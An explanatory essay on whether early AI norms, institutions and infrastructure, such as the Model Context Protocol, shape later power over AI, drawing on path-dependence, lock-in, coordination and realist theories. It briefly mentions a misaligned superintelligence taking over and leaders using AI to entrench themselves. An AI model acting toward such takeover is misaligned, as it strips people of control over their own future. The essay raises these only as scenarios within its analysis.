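# Can early norms and infrastructure shape who later holds power over AI?

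## What the question asks

Companies, governments and engineers are writing the first common rules for advanced AI, including technical conventions, laws and company charters. They are also building the systems it will run on. Researchers disagree about whether these early arrangements will affect who later holds power over AI, or whether those who end up strongest will simply replace them.

The Model Context Protocol is a small example. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as searching a firm's files. To do this it has to connect to other software, and developers used to write a separate connector for each service. In November 2024 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a common specification for these connections, which it described in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Its rival OpenAI adopted it four months later,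 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Within about a year Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also supported it, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025).

Could a choice like that affect who controls AI in twenty years? The protocol covers only how an agent and a service exchange requests. But narrow technical choices can include larger ones. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives some examples from the software now used to build agents: whether a system records an agent's authority to act or leaves it implied in the text of its instructions, and whether limits on resources apply before the agent chooses an action or only afterwards. Once thousands of programs are built around one answer, changing it means changing all of them. That is still far from control over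 AI, and much of the disagreement about how far comes from people using the same words to mean different things.

### Norms, institutions and infrastructure

Infrastructure is a shared technical system that other activity depends on. Networks, chips and data centres are infrastructure, and so are agent protocols, which set out how AI agents connect to tools, data, services or one another.

An institution is a lasting set of rules, with bodies to apply them, that assigns rights and decisions. It can change while the infrastructure it governs stays the same, as happened in December 2025 when Anthropic gave its protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to Model Context Protocol, the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the engineers who already maintained the protocol kept control of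 its technical direction.

A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow largely because they expect others to follow it and to object to breaches. This is close to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), in which people prefer to conform on condition that they believe others conform and think one ought to. Brushing one's teeth is not a norm in this sense, since most people would do it even if others didn't. A norm can also shape behaviour without being visibly followed. The encyclopedia cites an anthropologist's report that starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. Suppose AI laboratories publish safety tests before releasing a model because each expects the others to do so and expects criticism if it doesn't. A laboratory that comes to believe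 its rivals have stopped, or that nobody minds any more, loses most of its reason to publish.

In *Economic Performance through Time*, the economist Douglass North (1993) used "institution" more broadly, to cover formal rules, informal norms and the way people enforce them. He called these "the rules of the game" and treated firms, parties and other organisations as the players. Keeping norms separate is more useful here because they change differently. Nobody has the authority to repeal a norm the way a legislature can repeal a law, yet norms that looked settled sometimes collapse within a few years.

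North also argued that those with the bargaining power to create formal rules usually create them to serve their own interests. So it matters which kind of power is meant. De jure power is assigned by formal rules, through votes, seats or legal ownership, for example. De facto power comes from wealth, weapons, capability or organisation, regardless of the formal rules. A regulator with the legal right to close a data centre has de jure power over it, while the only firm that knows how to run it has considerable de facto power. The two kinds of power affect each other. In the model in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008), a reform that shifts de jure power gives people a reason to invest in de facto power, and that investment can partly or completely offset the reform.

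### The early window

Early choices matter more if arrangements become harder to change later. The early window is the period when people can still choose or change an arrangement easily. Political scientists have a related idea, the "critical juncture". Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* describes a common picture of institutional history in which long stable stretches alternate with brief phases of flux, when much larger changes are possible. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies similar reasoning to European policy on AI software, arguing that the places to limit dependence on outside suppliers are those where standards have not yet consolidated.

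The window for shaping infrastructure probably doesn't close all at once, because people can still revise a design after it has started to become hard to replace. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists five versions of the Model Context Protocol. The latest, from July 2026, made the protocol stateless, which roughly means that a service no longer has to remember earlier requests to handle the next one. Developers were already downloading the protocol's software kits more than 90 million times a month in November 2025, eight months before that change, and more than 700 million times a month a year later. Wide adoption evidently did not stop the maintainers from reworking the design, but persuading everyone to switch to a competing protocol would be much harder.

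How long any window lasts also depends on how fast AI improves. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of progress take years or less. The philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his August 2025 essay. If he is right, twenty years might bring more technological upheaval than the whole last century, and an arrangement that would normally have decades to settle may get only a few years.

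### Control of what?

"Power over AI" covers control of four different things, and it is quite possible to hold one of them and lack the rest.

The most tangible infrastructure is computing hardware, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run their models. Whoever controls this hardware can refuse to let others use it or shut down a model running on it.

The question also covers AI models and access to them. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The developer can keep the file and let customers use the model over the internet, or it can publish the file. Hosted access spares users the cost of running the hardware, but *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that users can become dependent on the host, which also sets the limits on use. If the weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer has no practical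 way to recall it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats the choice between open and closed releases as one of the "foundational imprints" of AI, early decisions that have lasting effects on how people use the technology.

A third object of control is the set of rules that AI agents follow: the protocols they use, the permissions they need and the instructions their makers train into them. Firms that build no AI models often hold this control. An agent that cannot access a bank account or a company's database is of little use, so *Agentic Inequality* counts cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions among the gatekeepers.

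The last item is the proceeds, meaning the income and other gains that AI produces. A government could take a large share of the money through taxes even if every chip and model were privately owned. A company could control the best model in the world and still owe most of its profits to investors and suppliers.

These objects are stacked to some extent. *Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent needs infrastructure to run on, data to reason from and an objective to pursue, and that control at any layer of the infrastructure affects what is possible in the layers above it. In its example, a web browser's maker redesigns the interface that add-ons use, and every content blocker then has to work within the new limits, even if the maker had no content blocker in mind. By the same logic, an open agent protocol offers little protection to people who can run their agents only in one company's data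 centres. The answer may therefore be yes for one kind of control and no for another.

### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) traces the idea to the claim that a small initial advantage or a few random shocks could alter the course of history. Later writers stretched it to cover almost any process with increasing returns, in which an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Used this loosely, the term applies to nearly everything, so it is not very informative.

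Lock-in is supposed to mean something stronger, but writers disagree about what. In one common usage, it means that a past choice has made the alternatives unattainable. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, defines lock-in this way, and the philosopher Toby Ord similarly describes aspects of the future that are "almost impossible to change" in *The Precipice* (2020).

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) rejects that approach because it requires specifying who is unable to make the change. If officials, human or artificial, were designed to dislike a certain reform, it would be unclear whether they were unable to carry it out or merely unwilling. The paper instead defines lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature would turn out in the long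 run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that four groups each have a 25 percent chance of controlling most AI hardware in 2100. Two governments then sign an agreement that raises one group's chance to 90 percent, leaving the others to share the remaining 10 percent. Lock-in happens on the day of the signing, even though the group may not control anything yet and the agreement may be forgotten by 2100. The percentages are the forecasts of a hypothetical, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, so a pundit suddenly feeling sure of the outcome does not count as lock-in. The paper acknowledges that its definition cannot distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's opinions in place from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time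 and would still listen to a new argument.

MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that the word suggests a state nobody can leave, yet some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course at any moment and never will. Defining lock-in as a state that persists also has problems, because a loose standard for persistence includes cases that clearly don't belong, while a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. He also imagines either the United States or China becoming the dominant world power after superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but it could still matter enormously which of them had won. Finally, there is no sharp line between "notable" and ordinary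 uncertainty, so lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it is really a large amount of predictable path dependence.

He therefore prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and changes how good one should expect the future to be in a predictable direction. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) had already separated two of these conditions, namely how long a feature of the world lasts and how much of it is due to a particular decision, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

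### Three tests for a "yes"

MacAskill's conditions suit arguments about the very long run. For the question of who holds power over AI they need adjusting, mainly because an effect that lasted a mere sixty years would be plenty. An early norm, institution or piece of infrastructure shapes later power if it passes these tests:

1. The early choice could have gone otherwise.
2. Its effect outlasts a change in who is strong.
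3. People could have foreseen the direction of the effect when they made the choice.

The Model Context Protocol does not clearly meet the first condition. Every AI company had the same problem with custom connectors, so if Anthropic had published nothing, another firm would quite likely have produced a common specification before long. The protocol's content, such as how it handles permission, and the choice of who maintains it could more easily have been different.

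The test about changes in strength comes from North's point about bargaining power. If strong parties write rules to suit themselves, nobody can tell whether the rules have any effect while those parties stay strong. For example, a dominant company following its own protocol doesn't show that protocols matter. Better evidence comes after the company has declined or a government has stepped in, when the newcomers either keep the old arrangement or discard it. The test doesn't name a number of years because it depends on these changes in strength, and during an intelligence explosion the ranking of companies and states might change several times in a decade.

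Foresight is the most awkward requirement, because it is in tension with the first. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* explains that increasing returns make it nearly impossible to predict which path institutions will take, yet also make institutions very stable afterwards. If an outcome depended on small accidents, it is hard to see how anyone could have steered it. A partial way out is to predict something more modest than the winner. In 2024 nobody could know which agent protocol would spread, but it was reasonable to expect that if one firm kept sole control of that protocol, it would gain leverage over everyone else. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar conditional forecast, warning that if proprietary protocols dominate too early, they could build their constraints into the world's infrastructure before the field has matured.

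How strictly to apply the tests depends on the time span, because the evidence changes with it. There are direct records of effects over years, since people have already kept, amended or dropped protocols, charters and laws for AI. Effects over generations have to be judged by analogy with older technologies and political systems. MacAskill's example is the American constitution, whose liberal values have survived in modified but recognisable form for over 250 years. For much longer spans there are no records, so the case rests on argument alone. Finnveden and colleagues claim that institutions run by AGI could feasibly pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they mostly leave aside how likely this is. They put the probability that a trillion-year stable society is feasible at 20 percent or more, and are considerably more confident about millions of years on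 Earth.

The evidence for short-term and long-term influence is separate, but one may lead to the other. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its position for only ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If this is possible, an arrangement that lasts just long enough to be extended in this way could determine who holds power for much longer than anyone had in mind when setting it up.

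Answers to this question fall broadly into three views. The first is that early choices last, because people build on them until they become too hard to abandon. The second is that power overrides rules, because anyone who becomes strong enough can ignore or rewrite them. The third is that rules survive while power is divided, because anyone who breaks them has to deal with the response of others who hold power.

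## The view that early choices last: markets, expectations and incentives

### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

The best-known model behind the first view comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In it, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. The model has no powerful actors, since nobody owns A or B, promotes them or sets their price. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

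Half the adopters, type R, have a natural preference for A. The other half, type S, prefer B. Both types also get more out of a technology the more people already use it. Suppose a preference is worth 10 units and each earlier adopter adds 1:

| | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | 10 + number already using A | number already using B |
| S adopter | number already using A | 10 + number already using B |

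At first everyone follows their own taste. The two types arrive in random order, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. When A is 10 ahead, the two technologies are worth the same to an S adopter, who we assume still follows their taste and chooses B. At 11 ahead, A's extra users outweigh an S adopter's preference for B, so S adopters choose A too. Each new adopter then adds to A's lead, and everyone chooses A from then on. The market is locked in to A, although either technology could have taken it before the lead reached 11.

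If A and B start level, each wins half the time. Each fair toss increases the square of the lead by one on average, and lock-in happens when that square reaches 11 × 11, so it takes 121 adopters on average. If A instead starts with a lead of 5, perhaps because its developers were its first users, the average final lead must also be 5, because the tosses are still fair. The final lead is either 11 for A or 11 for B, so it averages 5 for A only if the odds are 16 to 6 in A's favor. A therefore wins with probability 16/22, or about 73 percent.

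A head start of five adopters therefore raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent, even though about a hundred more adopters have yet to choose before lock-in. But the size of this effect depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If each earlier adopter adds only 0.1 units, lock-in requires a lead of 101 and takes about 10,000 adopters, and the same head start raises A's chance to less than 53 percent.

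It also matters that the two groups are the same size. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix on simulation models, also covers unequal groups. With the original numbers, if 55 percent of adopters prefer A, A wins about 90 percent of the time from an even start and about 71 percent of the time when B has a head start of 5. Small accidents decide close contests, but they are much less likely to overturn a result most adopters already favored.

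Once lock-in has happened, reversing it gets more expensive as the gap grows. Suppose a government decides that B was the better choice and offers to pay new adopters to use it. When A leads by 11, an S adopter will return to B for 1 unit. When A leads by 50, an S adopter needs 40 units and an R adopter needs slightly more than 60. If the government pays both types, each new adopter shrinks the gap by one. Closing a gap of 50 then costs about 1,300 units in total, and closing a gap of 100 costs about 5,100. Doubling the lead roughly quadruples the cost, even without compensation for people who already own A.

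This is why Arthur thought that governments with a clear favourite should "tilt" the process at the outset. He argued that small subsidies to an excluded technology achieve nothing, while large ones may drive out its rival instead. Under diminishing returns, by contrast, the timing of a policy hardly matters, because adopters keep moving towards whichever option has fallen behind.

### Objections from foresight and from converters

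Critics of Arthur's model emphasize that its adopters are short-sighted. In one variation, everyone has the same taste. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. Everyone chooses A, even though B would have been worth more after the first thirty adoptions. The economic historian Douglas Puffert describes the reply that Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made in 1995. If B has such good prospects, someone can buy the rights to it, sell it below cost to the first adopters, and recover the money later. They argue that bad outcomes are unlikely to last if someone could profit from fixing them.

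Puffert answers that people rarely know the future payoffs of a new technology, so nobody can tell which one deserves the subsidy. He also points out that efficiency is not the only thing at stake. Two firms may both look ahead and spend heavily to establish their own standards, and one will still lose. This second point matters more for the question of power. The critics' remedy also requires an investor who can afford years of losses, so wealth can beat a head start. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) similarly accept that early adoptions need not bring lasting success when rival owners compete on price.

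The lock-in argument is also weaker because people can often connect two systems with a converter, a device or program that lets users of one work with users of the other. Suppose a converter gives each system's users 80 percent of the benefit of the other system's users. Each extra adopter in A's lead then adds only 0.2 to A's advantage, so lock-in requires a lead of 51 instead of 11, and a head start of 5 raises A's chance of winning to only 55 percent. With a perfect converter, no lead is large enough. Joining both systems has a similar effect, as Farrell and Klemperer note, because a newcomer can try the smaller one without losing contact with the larger one's users.

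Firms may not supply the converter, however. Katz and Shapiro (1985) find in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while weaker firms tend to favour it. In the model in *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, rival firms agree to provide cheap converters because these soften price competition, but not when network effects are very large, which is when a converter would do the most good. A converter also doesn't always keep both systems in use. David and Bunn (1991) show in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* that the rotary converter, which linked alternating current to direct current equipment, helped alternating current spread and push direct current out of the American power supply.

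### What people expect the others to do

People choosing a standard often have to guess what others will choose, and that guess can matter more than the standard's quality. In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the others, and there is more than one way to match. Arthur gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers can use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to be on the left, everyone else joins them, and no one would switch to the right for a small reward.

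People can settle on one option without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The booth is a focal point, an option people converge on because each expects the others to choose it, even though it has no great merit as a meeting place.

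The philosopher David Lewis built a general theory on this idea in *Convention* (1969). In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected, so residents settled on a convention that the original caller would ring again. Having the other person ring would have worked about as well. Precedent kept the convention going, because everyone who remembered what happened last time expected the others to remember it too.

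An early rule can have influence even if nobody can enforce it. For example, ten AI companies might need a common way for agents to identify themselves to websites, and each might be willing to accept any reasonable format. If one format has already been published and discussed, each company will expect the other nine to adopt it, and that is enough reason to do the same.

Katz and Shapiro modeled how such expectations affect a market. In their model, customers first guess how many people will join each network. Firms then choose how much to sell, and customers decide whether to buy at the resulting prices. An outcome is an equilibrium only if the guesses are right. The same costs and tastes can lead to several equilibria, some with a single seller and some with many. If customers expect a seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

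Suppose AI agents can hire one another in either of two identical marketplaces. Joining either costs 4 units. A marketplace is worth 10 to a member if everyone else is there and 2 if nobody else is. If people expect everyone to join the first, each would gain 6 by joining it and lose 2 by joining the second, so they all join the first. If they had expected everyone to join the second, they would all have joined that one, and their expectation would also have proved correct. Compatibility removes this effect. When all the products in Katz and Shapiro's model work together, the only equilibrium is one in which the firms share the market equally.

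Foresight does not prevent lock-in in these models. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the published version of his earlier paper, found that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse. Farrell and Klemperer explain why. A patient adopter who treats past choices as the best guide to future ones will compare the leading network at its full eventual size with the smaller one at its present size. An early lead is then even more valuable than in the coin-tossing example, and the belief that the minority network will never grow may prove correct simply because everyone holds it.

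Earlier adopters also get more say than later ones. Farrell and Klemperer mention a result nicknamed the "New Hampshire Theorem", after the state that votes early in American presidential primaries. Each player is better off moving earlier, whatever the players' preferences, because later players have to adapt to the choices already made. This can be efficient, but early adopters have little reason to consider what people will want decades later.

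Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms with identical preferences and complete information will not get stuck with a worse standard, because each firm knows that the others will follow it to the better one. When firms are uncertain whether others will follow, each may wait for another to go first, even if all of them would like to switch. A firm that switches alone loses the benefits of the old network without gaining those of a new one.

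Conventions do shift eventually. The economist Peyton Young modelled how in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). His players remember a sample of what others did recently and respond sensibly to it, but now and then they experiment or make a mistake. These deviations usually have no effect, but occasionally enough of them occur close together to persuade other players to change, and the whole population switches convention. If matching on convention A is worth 1 to a player and matching on convention B is worth 2, a player will leave A once more than a third of the others use B, but will leave B only when more than two thirds use A. Because switching to B takes fewer deviations than switching back, the population spends most of its time at B over an extremely long period, whatever convention it started with.

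Young's model qualifies Arthur's quite seriously, because the influence of the first few adopters eventually fades instead of lasting forever. This can take a very long time in a large population, since so many people have to deviate at once. An authority can shorten the process by telling everyone to switch on the same day, as the Swedish government did in 1967 when it moved traffic from the left to the right. It could do this because drivers believed that other drivers would obey.

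### Rules that create their own defenders

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that political institutions are harder to change than most products. He says increasing returns are common in politics, partly because people adapt to whatever rules they have. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes Pierson's use of North's remark that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. They learn the trade, buy ships and develop a strong interest in piracy continuing.

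Suppose a law requires every company using AI for important decisions to hire a licensed auditor. Before the law, there are no licensed auditors with interests to defend. Afterwards, auditing firms hire staff, universities offer courses, and the auditors form an association. If 10,000 companies each pay $8,000 a year for audits, and 20 auditing firms share that $80 million equally, each firm earns $4 million. Repeal would save each company only $8,000 a year, too little to justify sending someone to the capital, but it might put an auditing firm out of business. Because each auditing firm has so much more at stake, the auditors will attend a hearing on repeal that most of the companies will skip.

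The Sunlight Foundation lists four reasons Pierson gives for why politics is especially prone to this kind of self-reinforcement. One is that political action is mostly collective, so what one person can achieve depends on how many others join in, and an existing organisation has an advantage over one that has yet to be created. Another is that politics is dense with institutions. Companies design their contracts around a law, agencies write regulations under it, and other laws refer to it, so repealing it would disrupt them all.

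His next reason, the one most directly about power, is that people who hold political authority can use it to obtain more. A majority that redraws electoral districts after one victory has a better chance at the next election, and the opposition then has fewer seats with which to object. Unlike a government, the early users of A in Arthur's market cannot forbid anyone to choose B; they only make A more attractive.

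Finally, politics is complex and opaque. A firm with a bad product usually sees its sales fall, but a bad law may last for decades without any comparable signal. This is partly because people can't see what would have happened without the law, and partly because they disagree about what it was for.

Repeal is still possible, because the auditors' influence depends on the companies continuing to tolerate the fee and the legislature continuing to listen to interest groups. Pierson's mechanism explains why rules survive changes of mind and modest changes in who holds office, but it explains less about what happens when a rule's defenders face somebody who doesn't need their votes or money.

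### AI choices that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say they think the opportunity to settle some questions will have gone by the time AI can help with them. They discuss at length the objection that people can leave difficult questions to AI if it will soon be better than they are at designing institutions. In its simplest form, the objection is that superintelligence will either be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and take over, or it will do what people want and can solve the remaining problems for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster.

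One of their reasons is precedent. Governments are now forming norms and laws on autonomous weapons that could affect how large a drone army a country builds later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty, had lasted nearly 60 years effectively unchanged when they wrote. If the new agreements last even half as long, they could still be in force when companies start building industry in space. However, the old treaty hasn't been tested very hard, because for most of its life hardly anyone could afford to do what it forbids.

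They similarly argue that early decisions about protocols, laws and norms still shape the internet. Developers had put very little thought into the equivalent choices for AI agents, such as who is liable for an agent's actions or how to trace those actions to the person responsible.

The other reason is that human procedures take time, and faster technology doesn't necessarily speed them up. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator was trying to approve a vaccine as quickly as it could, but it still held its key meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law required it to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Treaties can take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a five-year treaty negotiation that began when the acceleration started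 would span at least fifty years' worth of ordinary progress, and the resulting draft would probably deal with outdated technology.

Time lags also affect who is in charge. Politicians serve terms of several years, chief executives often stay for about as long, and replacing either can take months. The people in office when superintelligence arrives will therefore probably make many of the most important decisions about it, including those about their own power. Some of them might use AI of intermediate ability to entrench themselves before superintelligence exists. If they then controlled the superintelligence, others could not use it to restore the balance of power.

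MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention deals that rivals will accept only while neither knows who will win. This idea belongs with the view that rules hold while power is divided. Precedents and time lags don't require such a deal, but they do depend on the early arrangement surviving the intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that norms established now could last that long.

### How a lasting standard can favour somebody

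Very little of this explains why anyone in particular would become powerful. The models of Arthur, Lewis and Young are mainly about why arrangements persist. Most people have used QWERTY keyboards or standard-gauge railways all their lives without taking orders from whoever chose the layout or the track width. Britons have driven on the left for centuries without this giving any group of them power over the others. A lasting arrangement gives someone power only if it is attached to something that brings its holder money or control over decisions.

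The simplest case is owning the design that becomes the standard. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes standard-setting as a coordination game in which the players also have conflicting interests. Suppose two firms each have their own design. If they fail to agree, each earns 4. If they agree, the firm whose design is chosen earns 9 and the other earns 6. The loser accepts 6 because it is better than 4. Neither firm has any reason to leave the agreement afterwards, so the standard and the unequal payoffs both last. The winner's extra 3 might come from patents it can license, a large base of existing customers who need not change anything, or a head start in making products that fit the standard.

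Lock-in also lets an owner raise its prices. Firms expect this, so they often compete by offering low prices early and recover the cost by charging more later. Farrell and Klemperer point out that with network effects, the early customers whose choices decide which firm wins may get the low prices, while those who arrive afterwards pay the higher ones. By the time AI is essential to most businesses, most of its users will probably be in the later group.

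An open standard such as the Model Context Protocol offers much less of this kind of income, but somebody still has to decide what goes into the next version. A standards body's charter might give its four founding companies permanent seats on a board of seven and require six votes to change the charter. Together, the founders could win any ordinary vote, and any two of them could block a reform of the board. Ten years later, they may account for only a tenth of the industry but still have the de jure power to make its rules.

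The other companies could always leave and write their own standard. The gap that Arthur's model describes deters them, because a company that leaves loses the benefit of sharing a standard with those that stay. The larger the gap, the worse the board can treat outsiders before they leave. Converters weaken the board, as they weaken lock-in, by making it easier to leave.

The first allocation of a scarce resource can matter long after the circumstances that produced it, even when no standard is involved, because an owner who later sells still keeps the proceeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. The land remained after that advantage had passed, and they argue that the modern Russian state is still powerful largely because it inherited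 that territory, despite the political upheavals in between. They suggest that a country or company leading in AI could gain a similarly lasting advantage by securing rare minerals, sites for power generation or resources in space before others realise how valuable these are.

The new owner still has to keep what it has taken. On Earth, states have usually held territory either with an army or because other states were willing to recognise the border. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first allocation of them could last indefinitely. Minerals and data centres have no such protection, and a government that wants them badly enough can seize them.

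Network effects can also make early adopters wait and follow later ones. This happens when the later group will choose a particular technology whatever anyone else does, and the earlier group mainly wants to be compatible with the later one. Farrell and Klemperer expect this to be rarer than ordinary lock-in, because it requires network effects that are strong for the first group and weak for the second. Advanced AI might create that combination, because a company whose AI systems could do the work of a whole industry would have much less need to be compatible with anyone, while everyone else would badly want access to those systems.

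## The view that power overrides rules

A company that didn't need access to other companies' customers could ignore the standards everyone else follows. People who believe power overrides rules think most rules are this fragile. Scholars have argued for this view by studying relations between states, politics within a country and bargaining between any two parties. Their arguments differ on how much early choices can matter.

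### States with no government above them

Scholars of international relations who hold this view call themselves realists. The political scientist John Mearsheimer (1994) gave a blunt version in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. He starts from five assumptions: states have no authority above them, each has some ability to hurt the others, none can be certain what the others intend, all of them want to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He argues that these assumptions, though none makes a state aggressive by itself, together lead states to fear each other, rely on themselves for protection and seek as much power as they can relative to their rivals.

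States still cooperate in this view, but not easily. Suppose a trade deal would earn one country 10 units and its rival 30. Both would be richer, but the first country may refuse because the rival could spend its extra 20 on weapons. States also worry that the other side will cheat. Mearsheimer thinks cheating is especially dangerous in military matters, where new weapons can shift the balance of power quickly and a cheater might win decisively before its victim can respond.

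He defines institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete. No world government enforces these rules, so states choose whether to obey them. He expects the most powerful states to write rules that preserve or increase their share of power, and he concludes that the rules have no independent effect on what states do. He thinks Cold War arms control fits this account because the agreements roughly matched the strength of the two sides and addressed the fear of cheating. A treaty between the United States and China to limit AI data centres might work under the same conditions. By the same reasoning, it would probably fail once either country gained a large lead.

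Mearsheimer's main example is NATO, the Western military alliance. He calls it essentially an American tool for managing power in the face of the Soviet threat, and says that the balance between the two blocs, not the alliance itself, kept the peace. He wrote that after the Soviet Union collapsed, NATO had to either disappear or change to fit the new distribution of power. NATO survived, and from 1999 it admitted several of the Soviet Union's former allies. This could count against him, since the institution outlived the threat it was built for, or in his favour, since an alliance that followed the distribution of power would expand into the territory of the side that lost. He predicted only that NATO would not stay as it was, so its survival is weak evidence on whether rules have an effect of their own.

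### Choosing between deals that everyone would accept

Mearsheimer writes mainly about war. Technical rules for communications are more like AI protocols, because everyone usually gains from having some common rule. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that power still decides which rule they get.

Krasner was criticising a view borrowed from economics, in which bad arrangements persist because people lack information or haven't found the right design. On that view, a better design can make somebody better off without hurting anyone. But eventually the parties run out of such improvements and reach what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The frontier has many points, and Krasner thought the disputes over global communications were about which one to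 choose.

In the earlier example of two firms with rival designs, power can decide which design becomes the standard. Each firm earned 4 alone, while a common standard gave 9 to the firm whose design was chosen and 6 to the other, so those payoffs don't determine whose design wins. Now suppose one firm grows until it can earn 7 alone. It will reject its rival's design, which would give it only 6. The rival still earns only 4 alone, so it will accept 6. The larger firm's design is now the only one both firms will accept, although neither design has improved and nobody has broken a rule.

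Krasner compared four areas of international communications:

| Area | What states faced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and television broadcasting | Disagreement about basic principles, very unequal power | No common rules, and stronger states did as they pleased |
| Remote sensing, such as photographing countries from satellites | The same | The same |
| Radio spectrum | A shared need to coordinate, more equal power | Common rules, with little conflict until the 1970s and then disputes over who got what |
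| Telecommunications | The same | Common rules, with little conflict until the 1980s and then similar disputes |

In international broadcasting, what people could hear depended mostly on transmitters, although both sides had legal arguments. A state with a powerful transmitter could reach listeners in another country without its government's consent, and that government's main remedy was to jam the signal. The Soviet Union began jamming Western stations in 1948 and resumed in 1980, according to *Jamming and the Law of International Communications*, although jamming was seldom completely effective. The Heritage Foundation's *Escaping the Soviet Radio Trap* reports that the United States and its allies protested that jamming broke international law, and that an international radio conference passed a resolution criticising it in 1984.

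The radio spectrum is different because two stations on the same frequency can ruin each other's signals. Even a strong state therefore wants some system for allocating frequencies, and for decades that shared interest kept conflict low. New technology then made shares of the spectrum more valuable. After a 1979 conference, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, described growing disagreements between countries over the spectrum and the orbit that communications satellites use. Krasner found that shifts in power, usually caused by new technologies, set off such disputes, and that relative bargaining power was the main influence on how they ended.

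One rule in satellite communications was easy to accept until somebody could break it. In the mid-1960s, when competition was a remote possibility, the members of INTELSAT, an international satellite organisation, gave it the exclusive right to run the global commercial system. By the late 1960s, rival systems had become commercially feasible, and the economist Marcellus Snow writes that the exclusive right was easily the most controversial issue when the members renegotiated their agreements. The lack of controversy in the first few years was therefore weak evidence that the rule could restrain anyone.

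Krasner argued that earlier institutional choices did little to constrain states once their interests and capabilities had changed. He still thought institutions mattered, since everyone would have been worse off without common rules on the spectrum. The distinction matters for AI because power is about who gets the larger share, and a protocol can be indispensable without affecting that.

This kind of explanation risks being circular. If we judge who had more bargaining power by who got the better deal, power will explain every outcome. To avoid this, we have to measure power before the deal, for example by counting satellites or comparing how well each side could manage without an agreement. It also helps to look for cases where the side that seemed stronger lost.

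### How an elite can buy back what it loses

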